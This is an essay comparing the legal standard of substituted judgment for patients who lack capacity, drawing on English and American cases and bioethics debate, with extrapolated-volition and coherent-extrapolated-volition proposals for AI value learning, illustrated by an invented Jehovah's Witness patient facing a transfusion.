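# Substituted judgment in law and extrapolated volition in AI value learning

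## What does each approach ask?

Substituted judgment is a legal standard for making decisions on behalf of a person who cannot make them. The decision-maker, often a relative, tries to work out what that person would choose if able, and acts on that. The decision is usually medical, such as whether to accept or refuse treatment for someone who is unconscious after an accident or whose dementia prevents them from following what their doctors say. Extrapolated volition is a proposal from artificial intelligence research that a very advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, reasoned better and were more the people they wish to be, rather than on what they ask for.

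Both approaches rely on a hypothetical choice, the one a person would make under stated conditions that do not hold. A judge who asks what an unconscious patient would say imagines her awake and thinking clearly. Someone who extrapolates her volition also imagines her better informed, and perhaps wiser or kinder.

### Capacity and surrogates

Adults normally decide about their own treatment, even if their doctor disagrees. That changes only when the patient lacks capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, which covers England and Wales, defines capacity roughly as the ability to understand, retain and weigh the information relevant to a decision and to communicate a choice. Under the Act, a doctor must assume that a patient has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and may not infer incapacity merely from an unwise decision. A patient who can retain the information only briefly may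 still have capacity.

State-appointed lawyers wrote the Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) as a model for any American state to adopt. Its slightly shorter definition requires the patient to understand the nature and consequences of the decision, including the main risks and benefits, and to be willing and able to communicate it, with help if necessary.

Under both statutes, capacity is judged for each decision, not for the person as a whole. The commission's commentary gives the example of a patient who can't grasp the risks of the treatments on offer but knows that she wants her grown child to decide for her. She has the capacity to appoint the child but not to choose the treatment. Capacity can also return. If an infection makes a patient delirious, the finding of incapacity lapses once the delirium clears with the infection, and she decides for herself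 again.

A surrogate is whoever decides for a person who lacks capacity. The commission's model act covers three kinds: an agent, whom the patient appointed in advance; a guardian, whom a court appointed; and a default surrogate, typically a close relative, who decides when there is no agent or guardian to act. When a court makes the decision itself, it is convenient to call the court a surrogate too.

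### The order of standards

The law offers a surrogate two standards for deciding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes substituted judgment as the attempt to reconstruct what the patient would have wanted in the circumstances at hand if she had capacity. This standard rests on respect for autonomy. If doctors must defer to a patient's decisions while she can make them, then once she cannot, they should defer to the decision she would have made. Under the best interests standard, which rests on beneficence, the surrogate asks what would be good for the patient. Courts and doctors have traditionally applied this standard rather generically, asking what a reasonable person would want and looking to goods such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

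Surrogates usually work through three standards in order. If the patient left an advance directive, the surrogate follows it. (An advance directive is an instruction about future treatment, often called a living will, or an appointment of an agent, or both.) If no directive helps, the surrogate applies substituted judgment, using what he knows of the patient's past decisions and values. Best interests comes last, for patients whose wishes nobody can discover or who never had capacity. The American Medical Association (AMA) similarly advises physicians to help a surrogate apply best interests only when the patient's preferences and values are unknown and nobody can reasonably infer them.

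American statutes put this into law with small differences. The commission's model act combines the first two steps in one duty, so the surrogate must follow the directive and the patient's "other goals, preferences, and wishes" as far as he knows them or can reasonably find them out. The drafters say in their comment that this is usually called substituted judgment. Utah was the second state, after Delaware, to enact the act (Medical Futility Blog, *Utah Enacts Revised Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, 2025). Its provision, *Duties of agent or default surrogate* (Utah Code, 2025), has the same order of duties and took effect on 1 January 2026. Section 4714 of the California Probate Code sets a similar rule for surrogates.

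The order is not universal, though. In England and Wales, every decision for a person who lacks capacity must be in that person's best interests, which according to the government's explanatory notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* "is not a test of 'substituted judgement'". The decision-maker must consider the person's past and present wishes, and any convictions that would probably have influenced the person's own decision. The hypothetical choice is therefore one consideration among several, and according to the notes none has priority over another. Parliament dealt with advance refusals of treatment in separate sections of the Act, outside this balancing. Germany is closer to the American pattern. According to *Living will*, from the German bioethics reference centre DRZE, those responsible for a patient without an applicable living will must determine the patient's presumed will and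 observe it. Under the statute, in Universitätsmedizin Mainz's *Gesetz ueber Patientenverfuegungen*, the court-appointed custodian must base that finding on concrete indications, such as things the patient said or wrote.

The two standards are somewhat closer than their names imply. Best interests now takes more account of the individual patient than it traditionally did, even in America. A Utah surrogate who reaches that last step must give primary consideration to what the patient is communicating now, in words or otherwise, and must consider her values as far as he can learn them. The remaining difference is how much weight the patient's wishes carry. If a Utah surrogate knows what the patient would have wanted, that settles the decision, while an English decision-maker with the same knowledge must still weigh it with other considerations.

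### Value learning and extrapolated volition

AI developers face a problem similar to the surrogate's. They want a system to act on what people value, but nobody can give it a complete list. Value learning is the attempt to infer what people value from evidence such as their choices and statements, so that an AI can act on it. An AI that did only this would be trying to identify the values a person actually has, somewhat like a surrogate working from a patient's letters and her friends' memories.

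An extrapolated-volition proposal adds a step called idealization, which means any improvement made to the person in the hypothetical, such as more information, better reasoning, or better character. A person's extrapolated volition is what she would want after a specified idealization, as computed by someone else. The question of what she "would want" has no definite answer until someone specifies which improvements to make and how far to take them.

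*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives the example of a friend who asks you for orange juice from the refrigerator. There is none, so you bring lemonade, because you think your friend would want it if he could see what you see. The only idealization here is that he knows what is in the refrigerator. Other examples in the article go further. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the plan after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, and believes he does it out of goodness, might stop if he could see how much of his motive was bitterness. The lemonade changes only the means to the friend's aim, while the person who wanted revenge ends up with a different aim.

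The best-known proposal of this kind is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should act where the extrapolated volitions of humankind agree. Tarleton (2010), in a paper also titled *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, saw the attraction as being that nobody has to program in a particular moral theory, because the system discovers what goals people would want on reflection. According to Arbital, CEV is meant for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated target, not for a first attempt. It would run on top of a separate system that learns goals, so value learning would be a component of CEV rather than a competitor to it.

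### The case of Ada

An invented case helps show how the approaches differ. Ada is fifty-four and has been a Jehovah's Witness since her twenties. Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they read the Bible as forbidding them. Before two earlier operations, Ada calmly refused blood after her surgeons had explained the risks. She never signed an advance directive or said what should happen if she could not speak for herself. Now a road accident has left her unconscious and bleeding, and her doctors expect her to die without a transfusion. Her brother, who does not share her faith, is her surrogate.

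Ada's case is interesting because she was not awake and had not signed a directive that covered this emergency. If she had been awake, she would have had capacity and would have refused, and the doctors could not have treated her refusal as proof of incapacity just because they thought it unwise. If she had signed such a directive, her brother would have had to follow it.

Under substituted judgment, her brother asks what Ada would choose if she had capacity. His evidence is her two refusals and her thirty years of religious practice. Unless he knows of something that points the other way, such as a recent loss of faith, the answer is that she would refuse. He may think her belief absurd, but that doesn't affect the answer, because his task is to report her view.

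Under best interests, he asks what is good for Ada. In most American states he would not reach this question, because he already knows enough about her wishes. If he did reach it, survival and recovery would count for nearly everything on the older, generic reading, and she would get the blood. On the English reading, he and the doctors must also weigh her beliefs and values, and the official notes specifically mention religious beliefs, so the outcome is harder to predict. A decision-maker can order the transfusion without finding Ada's belief mistaken, by treating it as a fact about her that other considerations outweigh.

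Someone computing Ada's extrapolated volition asks instead what she would want done about this transfusion if she knew more, had considered more arguments and understood herself better. Her refusals no longer settle the question, because she made them with the knowledge she had at the time. The relevant knowledge now includes the history of the doctrine, the arguments for other readings of the passages behind it and, if anyone can know this, whether God forbids transfusion. It also includes facts about Ada herself, who might discover that she had kept to the rule mainly for fear of losing her congregation, or that it mattered to her even more than she had realised.

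Extrapolation reopens Ada's belief to question without assuming that it is wrong. If the belief is true, more knowledge would confirm it, and the extrapolated Ada would refuse blood with better reasons than before. She might also doubt the doctrine but still refuse out of loyalty to a promise, or she might accept the blood. Her brother could carry out substituted judgment without any opinion on scripture, and an English judge could weigh her faith without testing it. But anyone extrapolating her volition has to judge how further knowledge and argument would affect her belief, and for a religious belief that comes very close to judging whether it is true.

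### Where the comparison is uneven

Ada's case applies extrapolated volition to one patient and one treatment, which makes it look more like a legal test than it is in Yudkowsky's proposal. That proposal, CEV, was never meant as a rule for individual medical decisions. Ada's brother acts for her alone, so he never has to reconcile her wishes with a stranger's. Under the commission's model act, he owes her a fiduciary duty, which means he must act with care and loyalty and put her wishes and interests ahead of his own. CEV takes in all currently existing humans, so the method has to establish where they would agree.

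The two approaches also differ in scope. Ada's brother must decide whether to consent to a transfusion. Some surrogates serve for years and make many decisions, but their authority covers only health care, with some exceptions, and lasts only while the patient lacks capacity. For instance, a default surrogate cannot consent to sterilization in a state where a guardian would need a court's permission. Arbital describes a CEV system as having an "autonomous open-ended mission". A mistake about Ada could kill her or make her live with something she abhors, while a mistake in a CEV system's mandate could affect everybody for as long as the system runs.

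Ada is also silent, so others have to guess what she would want. Some patients without capacity can still speak. Under the model act, a patient who hears that she lacks capacity can object, and her objection restores her right to decide unless she withdraws it, a court or a second professional confirms the finding, or the emergency is too urgent to wait. She can also bar a particular relative from acting as her default surrogate, even if she lacks the capacity to make a directive. Most of the people whose volitions a CEV system would extrapolate have full capacity. They can say what they want today, hear the system explain what they would want if they were wiser, and disagree.

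## What does the law change about the person when it imagines their choice?

Before Ada's brother can report what she would choose, he has to imagine her awake and decide what else about her would be different. For example, he has to decide whether she knows how badly she is hurt, and whether a doctor explains the options or she has only her memory of earlier operations. English judges had to answer questions like these in cases about money long before surrogates faced them in hospitals.

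### Gifts from the estates of "lunatics"

In the early nineteenth century, English courts managed the property of people the law called lunatics, and could spend it only for their benefit. When a rich person lost capacity, a judge could not use the money to help relatives in need, even if the owner clearly would have. As Phillips and Wendler explain in *Clarifying substituted judgement* (2014), the courts got around this in *Ex parte Whitbread* (1816) and some later cases by considering how the owner would have wanted to use the money. In the Massachusetts case *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, Justice Liacos (1977) described the *Whitbread* court as putting itself in the lunatic's place, as nearly as it could, and acting on the motives that would have moved him.

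*The Substituted Judgment Standard* (Broström, 2007) summarizes a legal history by Louise Harmon, in which courts went back and forth between asking what any reasonable lunatic would do and asking what the particular lunatic would do if reasonable. Under the first test, a relative had to show little more than that the request was sensible. The second was harder to abuse because it required evidence about the individual.

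For a long time, judges imagined a somewhat generic person. According to *In the Matter of P* (Lewison, 2009), an English judgment that reviews the older cases, judges before 1926 ordered a voluntary payment only if the owner would undoubtedly have made it, unless he was "a very oddly constituted person". Typical payments were subscriptions to local charities, which any sane landowner would make, and the cost of educating the heir.

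Parliament later put the hypothetical into the Mental Health Act 1959, which let a judge provide for anyone for whom the patient might be expected to provide "if he were not mentally disordered". In *Re L (WJG)*, reported in 1966, Mr Justice Cross had to decide how much those words changed about the patient. The patient had no friends, lived at the state's expense, had no opportunity to spend his money and had no prospect of marrying or having a family. Cross assumed that the man became sane just long enough to review his situation, knowing that he would then return to his previous condition. A man in that position has much less reason to keep his money than a man cured for good, who would probably keep it because he would have a life to spend it on.

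Cross reached this conclusion by reading the statute closely. As Lewison reconstructs the argument, the Act required one false assumption, that the patient was not mentally disordered. Cross asked whether any other assumption necessarily followed from it and decided that none did, so he had to take the patient as he was in every other respect.

### The five assumptions of *Re D(J)*

From 1969 the court could also make a will for a patient. *The rise of statutory wills and the limits of best interests decision-making* (Harding, 2015) describes the leading case on how to do this, *Re D(J)* (1981). D had five children. Her will left her house and its contents to the daughter who lived with her, and divided the rest among all five. D then sold the house. Under the rule of ademption, a gift of a particular thing fails if the owner no longer has it when she dies, so the daughter would have received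 no more than her siblings. The court made a new will that in effect restored D's original plan. The judge, Sir Robert Megarry, listed five assumptions that a court should make whenever it writes a will for somebody else.

He began with Cross's device of imagining that the patient has a brief lucid interval when the court makes the will. The interval gives her capacity, but only for the decision at hand. In a later case about a woman who had never had capacity, Mr Justice Hoffmann said that the court assumes full capacity "for the sole purpose of making a gift or will". The interval is also set in the present, so D's decision is the one she would make with the house already sold, rather than the one she made when she still owned it.

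The second assumption is that, during the interval, she has full knowledge of her past and fully realises that she will relapse as soon as she has signed, and that her prognosis will be what it actually is. A real patient with advanced dementia might have forgotten that she ever had a house, or be unaware that she is ill. If the imagined patient did not foresee the relapse, she might keep her money for a recovery that nobody expects, and the court would arrange her affairs as if that recovery were going to happen.

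Third, the court must consider the actual patient and not a hypothetical one. If she had strong dislikes, deep affections or vigorous religious or political views before she lost capacity, the court keeps them when it imagines her choice. Megarry allowed some adjustment for time, because strong feelings can mellow into indifference and even family feuds can fade. This adjustment doesn't improve her character. If she quarrelled with her sister twenty years ago, the judge asks whether the quarrel would still matter to her, and it may.

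The fourth assumption is that competent solicitors advise her. Since the court is really drafting the will, Megarry saw no sense in drafting it as if by someone who knew nothing about ademption or lapse (the rule that a gift fails if its recipient dies first). D's plan would have worked with good advice, because a solicitor could have told her what selling the house would do to her daughter's gift. Most of this advice helps her carry out wishes she already has. But the imagined solicitor also draws her attention to matters that anyone making a will should bear in mind, which could lead her to consider a relative she would otherwise have overlooked. As Harding notes, she need not follow the advice.

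Finally, the court assumes that in all normal cases the patient takes "a broad brush to the claims on his bounty, rather than an accountant's pen". It doesn't add up every kindness a neighbour did for her and repay each at its value. The other assumptions make the imagined patient better informed than the real one, but this one stops the judge from making her more exact than people usually are when they divide up their property.

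The table puts the five assumptions together with the rule from *Re L (WJG)* that the patient's circumstances stay as they are.

| Feature of the person | Changed or fixed | What the judge assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Changed | She has full capacity, for this decision only |
| Memory | Changed | She knows her whole past |
| Foresight | Changed | She knows that she will relapse, and with what prognosis |
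| Advice | Changed | A skilled solicitor advises her |
| Reasonableness | Changed a little | She acts reasonably, and feelings "beyond reason" have no effect |
| Affections and dislikes | Mostly fixed | She keeps them, with allowance for feelings that would have faded |
| Religion and politics | Fixed | She keeps her views, however vigorous |
| Health and circumstances | Fixed | Her prognosis, money and relationships are what they really are |

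The reasonableness requirement in the table idealizes the patient's character, as opposed to her knowledge. Megarry said that the court should make the will that the actual patient would have made "acting reasonably", ignoring any antipathies or affections that are "beyond reason". People with capacity face no such limit. Harding describes the general principle in England and Wales as being that adults choose who inherits from them, within legislation that provides for dependants. A mother can therefore leave a grown son nothing because he forgot her birthday. If she loses capacity before she makes her will, a judge may find that the grudge is beyond reason and give him a share, which makes the imagined mother slightly fairer than the real one.

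It is hard to say how much fairer the imagined person is, because Megarry's assumptions include no test for when a feeling is beyond reason. The wording seems to cover only extreme cases. He says the court must respect religious and political views, so a judge who took the same approach to Ada could not correct her doctrine, even if the judge found it absurd. The Court of Appeal approved Megarry's principles in *G v Official Solicitor* (2006). Lord Justice Mummery summarised them by saying that the court does for the patient what she "would fairly do for herself" with a competent solicitor's advice. The word "fairly" again suggests a small improvement. According to Mental Health Law Online's note on the case, the patient's family were in dispute, and the court concluded that she would have chosen the independent receiver as her executor.

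England has since adopted a best-interests standard, but Megarry's list is still useful because few statements of substituted judgment are so explicit about what changes about the person and what stays the same.

### Saikewicz and Quinlan

American courts applied substituted judgment to medical treatment, where a mistake about what to hold fixed could shorten a patient's life by months or make him suffer pointlessly. Liacos's opinion in *Saikewicz* concerned Joseph Saikewicz, a sixty-seven-year-old who had lived in Massachusetts state institutions since 1923. He had a profound intellectual disability, with a mental age of about two years and eight months. He was physically strong and generally healthy, but he could not speak and communicated by gestures and grunts. When staff had treated him for other conditions, he could not tell them whether he was in pain. The only relatives anyone could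 find were two sisters, who preferred not to be involved.

In April 1976 doctors found that he had an invariably fatal form of acute leukemia. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, and without pain. Chemotherapy offered a 30 to 40 per cent chance of remission, typically lasting between two and thirteen months. It would first make him sicker, with severe anemia, a higher risk of infection and probably nausea. Staff would have to run drugs into his veins for twelve or twenty-four hours a day, for up to five days at a time. He could not cooperate with this, so the doctors expected to have to restrain him to keep him from pulling out the lines. The restraint could cause complications such as pneumonia.

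The trial judge found that most people with leukemia who can make an informed choice take chemotherapy, but ordered no treatment for Saikewicz. A simple reading of substituted judgment might seem to require treatment, because with capacity Saikewicz would be like those other patients, and there was no evidence that he differed from them in his attitude to risk or death. The state's highest court upheld the order in July 1976. Saikewicz died that September of pneumonia, a complication of the leukemia, without pain or discomfort. The court published its reasons the following year.

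Liacos wrote that the decision should be the one Saikewicz would make if competent (the usual American word for having capacity), but "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". The majority who choose chemotherapy know why they feel ill, and hope makes the pain tolerable. Saikewicz would have felt the same pain without knowing why. Comparing him with other patients therefore works only if we change what they know. Liacos suggested asking whether most people would agree to chemotherapy if they knew only that something unfamiliar would happen to them, that it would hurt, that people would take them to a strange place and perhaps tie them down, and that the advantages depended on ideas they could not understand. Nobody had surveyed patients on that question, but clearly fewer would agree.

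This reasoning involves two versions of Saikewicz, one who has capacity and makes the choice, and one who lacks it and undergoes the treatment. The chooser understands leukemia, remission and death, and he knows that the man who goes through the chemotherapy will not. Cross's patient was in much the same position when he reviewed his affairs, knowing that his sanity would not last. In both cases the judge imagines the patient as having capacity only while he makes the choice.

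Of the trial judge's six reasons against treatment, four would matter to any patient: the side effects, the low odds of remission, the certainty of immediate suffering, and Saikewicz's age, which lowered his chances. The fifth, his inability to cooperate, made the judgment specific to him. The sixth was the quality of life possible for him even in remission, which made Liacos uneasy. He firmly rejected any suggestion that a disabled man's life was worth less, and kept the phrase "quality of life" only by reading it as referring to the pain and disorientation the chemotherapy would cause. His unease was justified, because a judge who counts a patient's incapacity as a fact about how the treatment will feel could easily slip into counting it as a reason the patient's life matters less.

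Liacos insisted that the test was subjective and aimed at what this individual wanted and needed, even if most people would think his choice unwise. But the man had never been able to express a view about medical treatment, so the court had little subjective evidence. Liacos accepted that it had to rely more on general considerations, such as the supposed inability of people with profound disabilities to fear death.

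The New Jersey Supreme Court had decided *In re Quinlan* shortly before, in 1976. Karen Ann Quinlan was twenty-one when she stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. She was left on a respirator in a persistent vegetative state, unaware of her surroundings. Her father asked for authority to disconnect the respirator. Chief Justice Hughes imagined Karen miraculously lucid for an interval, aware of her condition and with the same prognosis, and had no doubt that she could then choose to stop the machine. This is very close to Cross's interval of sanity. The court let her guardian and family judge whether she would have made that choice, and added that the overwhelming majority of people would choose the same way in her circumstances.

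For Karen, that appeal to the majority was fairly safe. As Liacos pointed out, anybody with such massive brain damage would be similarly and totally incapacitated, so what most people would want in her position is some guide to what she would have wanted. Her future incapacity also mattered differently from Saikewicz's, because she would not experience the respirator at all once the lucid interval ended, while he would experience every hour of his treatment without understanding it. Karen's father could also draw on years of apparently close and affectionate life with her, while Saikewicz's court-appointed guardian had no such history with him.

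### What "if competent" leaves open

Surrogates at the bedside are usually told to decide as the patient would if competent, a much shorter instruction than Megarry's. Taken literally, it can produce nonsense. Phillips and Wendler give the example of a woman who has had a stroke. If she were competent, she presumably would not have had the stroke, so she would have no reason to take medicine for it, but that doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

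Some philosophers have tried to solve this problem with possible-worlds semantics, which evaluates a statement about what would have happened by looking at relevantly similar situations in which its "if" clause is true. The surrogate would have to consider situations in which the woman has had her stroke but can still decide. *Counterfactual reasoning in surrogate decision making* accepts that this approach may avoid the problem, but argues that its defenders misunderstand the moral reasons for using substituted judgment. The courts' practical answer was to imagine a patient who is lucid for ten minutes and knows the condition she will return to, which gives her every reason to think about her stroke.

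The more serious objection is that the short instruction has no definite content. *What the patient would have decided* (Broström, Johansson and Nielsen 2007) points out that it does not specify how competent the surrogate should imagine the patient to be. Broström explains in his thesis that it also leaves open her beliefs, values, commitments, emotions and mood, and the circumstances in which she decides. He describes several ways to fill these gaps. The surrogate could ask what the patient would have decided when she last had capacity or when she was most capable, or what decision would have been characteristic of her general personality. The surrogate could also idealize, by asking what she would have decided under favorable conditions.

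These can give different answers for the same patient. Suppose Martin, who is seventy, has a severe stroke and needs an operation followed by a long rehabilitation. In his last months with capacity, he was grieving for his brother and told friends he had had enough. At fifty, he had worked hard to recover from a bad climbing accident and was proud of it. On most medical matters, he did what his wife suggested. He never knew how well people usually recover from his kind of stroke. If the surrogate imagines him as he last was, he refuses the operation. If the surrogate imagines him at the height of his powers, as he was at fifty, he accepts it. If the surrogate asks what would be characteristic of him, he would turn to his wife. If the surrogate imagines him fully informed, the answer depends on the facts about recovery and how much they would have swayed him while he was grieving.

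Megarry's assumptions settle some of this. They take Martin as he was before he lost capacity, so the surrogate cannot go back to the climber he was at fifty just because she admires that man more. They also give him full knowledge of his prognosis and an adviser. But they don't settle how to treat his grief, which might be part of the actual patient, like a political conviction, or a feeling that would have faded by now. So the objection damages the short formula more than the courts' version, though it has some force against both. It hardly matters for patients such as Ada, who refuses blood on any completion that leaves her beliefs unchanged.

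Broström favors some idealization. In work with Mats Johansson, he argues that the surrogate should imagine a patient who knows the relevant facts, has thought the matter through and is not under the undue influence of other people. That goes further than Megarry, whose patient takes advice but need not think very hard about it. Broström also argues that the right way to complete the test depends on why anyone should follow a hypothetical choice. The usual reason is respect for autonomy. But *Is hypothetical consent a substitute for actual consent?*, also by Broström and Johansson, argues that the main reasons for letting people make their own choices seem not to apply when the choice is merely hypothetical. When a patient really decides, she exercises her judgment, may enjoy being in control and becomes accountable for the result, none of which happens when her brother imagines her deciding.

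Broström instead proposes that substituted judgment expresses respect for the patient by taking up her perspective and interpreting it charitably. On this view, the surrogate doesn't need to specify the hypothetical completely, only in a way that is not disrespectful. That would rule out imagining Martin at his most confused, but his surrogate would still have to choose between the grieving man and the fighter. Egonsson (2010), in *Some comments on the substituted judgement standard*, would drop the hypothetical choice and have the surrogate infer what the patient actually thought about such decisions. This removes much of the vagueness, but it helps only if the patient had thoughts from which to infer something.

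### The life the patient endorsed

Phillips and Wendler also want to do without the hypothetical, but they look for something broader than the patient's thoughts about treatment. Under their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate chooses whatever best promotes the life that the patient valued for herself. Most people have left some indication of this, even if they never discussed ventilators. For example, they may have cared above all about living independently, or believed in fighting on even when the odds were poor.

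Their argument starts from a distinction between two ways of respecting autonomy. The first is to respect a person's liberty by not interfering with her choices, wise or unwise. Nobody can do this for an unconscious patient who left no instructions, because she is making no choices. Paramedics who left her at the roadside would not be interfering with any choice of hers, but they would not be respecting her liberty either. The second way is to help a person's life go according to her own values and plans, which a surrogate can still do after she has lost capacity.

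In most cases the two approaches lead to the same decision, because people usually choose in line with their values. Phillips and Wendler therefore keep "what would she choose?" as a rule of thumb. They part company with it over mistakes. Imagine a patient who often misjudged probabilities. If he had capacity he might well misunderstand the risks of an operation, and on a literal reading his surrogate should reproduce the misunderstanding. Phillips and Wendler see no respect for him in that. (Megarry's imaginary solicitor deals with some errors of this kind, but a man can take advice and still get the odds wrong.)

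Their best example is a patient who always refused injections and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she refused because her religion treats the inside of the body as sacred, the surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. But if she was simply afraid of needles, thought the fear baseless, regretted it and could never overcome it, refusing on her behalf would not help her live the life she wanted, even though she would still refuse if competent. Another example is a man who loved his family but became angry under the stress of medical decisions, ignored their interests and apologized afterwards. His surrogate should consider the family's interests, as his apologies suggest he wanted to do himself.

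This is also a limited form of idealization, but here the patient provides the standard for the improvement. The surrogate may set aside the fear of needles because the patient had disowned it. For Ada, whose religion was a large part of the life she valued, the approach leads to a refusal of blood. As the previous section suggested, she may have kept to the rule mainly for fear of losing her congregation. Her brother would have a reason to reconsider the refusal if she had told him about this fear and said she was ashamed of it, but not if the fear is only his theory about her, since she never disowned it.

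When the life a patient valued fits several options equally well, Phillips and Wendler say, the surrogate has no single right answer to find. For example, people choose their socks without consulting their deepest values, so it would be pointless to work out which pair an unconscious man would have picked. When a patient's values changed over time, the surrogate follows the latest ones she held while she had capacity. That rule would rule out the fifty-year-old Martin, unless his pride in fighting back had lasted. But it doesn't settle whether a few months of grief count as a change in the life he endorsed.

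Two critics doubted that the proposal changed much. Phillips and Wendler's reply, *Clarifying and defending the endorsed life approach to surrogate decision-making* (2015), reports Rebecca Dresser's view that, in practice, surrogates and clinicians will respond to roughly the same concerns under either interpretation. Ho Mun Chan also thought the proposal was not significantly different from the standard one. They have a point about most cases. The two interpretations do give different answers in the needle example, but only because it specifies what the patient thought about her own fear, which surrogates often won't know. Phillips and Wendler themselves believe that people often already understand the standard their way. In their original paper, they cite one study suggesting that surrogates see their task as honoring the patient's values, but concede that there is little data.

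### How much weight the answer should carry

Unlike Phillips and Wendler, the philosopher Daniel Brudney keeps the surrogate's question but disputes how much the answer should count. In a 2009 article, he argued that a patient who has lost capacity is no longer determining anything for herself: "The will is not in the picture." He thought surrogates should ask what she would choose for the sake of authenticity, by which he meant continuing the life she had been living. But an authentic life can include false beliefs and poor reasoning, so he thought authenticity was easier to override than a competent person's decision. Phillips and Wendler replied that the man who kept losing his temper with his family had no reason to want that pattern continued, and that the life he valued should carry more weight than the life he happened to lead.

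In *Substituted Judgment and The Paradigm Case Mistake* (2025), Brudney gives the patient's imagined choice a weight that varies from patient to patient. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson summarize the article in their *American Journal of Bioethics* editorial, *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (2025). Brudney scores the patient's values on four "axes of authenticity". Two concern unity, roughly how steady the values were over time and how well they fitted together at any one time. The other two are how far the patient had reflected on and affirmed her values, and how committed she was to them.

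Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses. One has been devout for many years and scores highly on every axis. The other converted recently, is not particularly devout and has belonged to several faiths. Neither would accept a transfusion, and on the usual view that refusal decides both cases. Brudney thinks it nearly decides the first but may count for relatively little in the second. The mistake his title refers to is taking the devout patient as the model for everyone. Ada has practiced for thirty years and has calmly refused twice, so she is much closer to the first patient, and her brother would probably have to refuse blood on this view too. If she had joined the Witnesses last spring after trying three other churches, he could give more weight to saving her life.

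The journal published a set of replies. According to the editorial, even some commentators who shared Brudney's doubts were reluctant to give up the idea that patients should live by their own values, and others insisted even more strongly on finding out what the patient would have wanted and doing it. Sulmasy and Snyder criticized that search for its false accuracy and false certainty. In their own model, surrogates ask what is good for the patient in light of her values. Phillips and Wendler had earlier pointed out that this model might allow a transfusion for a young Jehovah's Witness with decades to live but refuse one for an old Witness. Weiss Goitiandia and Batten added that surrogates and clinicians struggle to turn a patient's values into a decision even when they know what those values are. In the editors' view, only John Lantos fully confronted Brudney's point that some uncertainty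 will remain however well people communicate their preferences. The editors wondered whether agonizing together over what the patient would have wanted might be worthwhile even if it cannot produce an accurate answer.

Brudney's proposal has an awkward consequence. If the recent convert were awake and had capacity, he could refuse blood, and his doctors would have to accept his refusal however shallow they thought his faith. Once he is unconscious, the same shallowness becomes a reason to give less weight to what he would have said. Phillips and Wendler raised a similar complaint against letting families' preferences override a patient's. They found it odd that the values of someone gradually losing capacity to Alzheimer's disease should govern her care until the day she crosses the threshold, and that other people's preferences could then override them. Brudney can answer that losing capacity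 does change something important, because doctors defer to the awake convert out of respect for a choice he is actually making, and an unconscious man is not making one. Whether that answer succeeds depends on whether a choice somebody would have made has any authority of its own, or is only evidence of what he cared about.

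## What do extrapolated-volition proposals change about the person?

A judge who follows Megarry's assumptions imagines the patient as somewhat better informed but otherwise much as she was. Extrapolated-volition proposals start from cases that look very similar. Yudkowsky introduces the idea with Fred, who must choose between two boxes, only one of which contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B.

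Fred chooses box A only because he wants the diamond and mistakenly believes it is there, when it is in box B. Someone who knew this could help by telling him, opening both boxes, handing him box B, or secretly moving the diamond into box A. They could even let him choose wrongly so that he learns to choose more carefully. But simply giving him box A would hardly be a favor. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. D's will in *Re D(J)* was a similar case, since she had decided to leave her daughter a particular house but wanted her to have the larger share.

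Yudkowsky's next question about Fred is much harder. He asks what Fred's volition would be about the code of a superintelligence if Fred were a hunter-gatherer from a place where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. Before he could answer, Fred would need years of teaching in several sciences. He would also have to face moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. Depending on chance events along the way, he would probably write quite different programs, and today's Fred might not recognize any of the men he could become. Yet some of his wishes already apply. He wouldn't want anybody to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips, though he may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is.

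Nobody can read a volition directly, so Fred's has to be worked out from facts about him. Yudkowsky calls the procedure for doing this a dynamic, and points out that calling a procedure a dynamic doesn't make it a good one. Someone could replace Fred with a potted plant, decode the waving of its leaves and report the result as Fred's volition. Whether a dynamic is good depends on which changes it makes to Fred and how far it takes them.

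### Distance, spread and muddle

Yudkowsky describes extrapolations with three rough quantities, which he expected to replace as he developed the theory. One of these, distance, measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the present person, and how firm the steps leading to it were. The person's actual decision is "ground zero". At short distance, the person would readily agree after an explanation. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument, after which the answer would seem obvious in retrospect. At long distance, the present person finds the answer completely incomprehensible, rather than outrageous.

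Distance has little to do with how dramatic the outcome is. Suppose the hospital has a blood-free fluid that could keep Ada alive, but she has never heard of it. She would agree to it as soon as a doctor explained what it was, so this extrapolation is short, even though it saves her life. An extrapolated Ada who accepts a transfusion is at least a medium distance away. The actual Ada would understand the suggestion, since she has discussed it with surgeons twice, but she would need a lot of study and argument before it seemed right to her, if it ever did.

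The other two quantities, spread and muddle, describe ways an extrapolation can fail to give a clear answer. Spread is unpredictability: your volition about a banana is spread if there is a 30 per cent chance that you will want one tomorrow and the outcome depends on things nobody can know or compute. You are muddled if your volition contradicts itself, so that you would reject the banana if you got it and complain indignantly if you didn't.

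Martin, the stroke patient from the previous section, has a spread volition if the recovery figures might or might not have swayed him while he was grieving. His surrogate still has to accept or refuse the operation because the stroke needs urgent treatment. Yudkowsky wants an AI in that position to avoid guessing. When spread and muddle are too high, an AI early in its development should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else suspend itself or shut down.

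### Knowing more and thinking faster

Yudkowsky defines CEV with a series of conditions and explains each separately. The first is that we "knew more", which he illustrates with the diamond. He also describes a more stubborn Fred, who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and who would still be indignant to find box A empty. Yudkowsky says this Fred's volition is muddled on this question. Ada is not stubborn in this way, since she refused blood knowing the risks.

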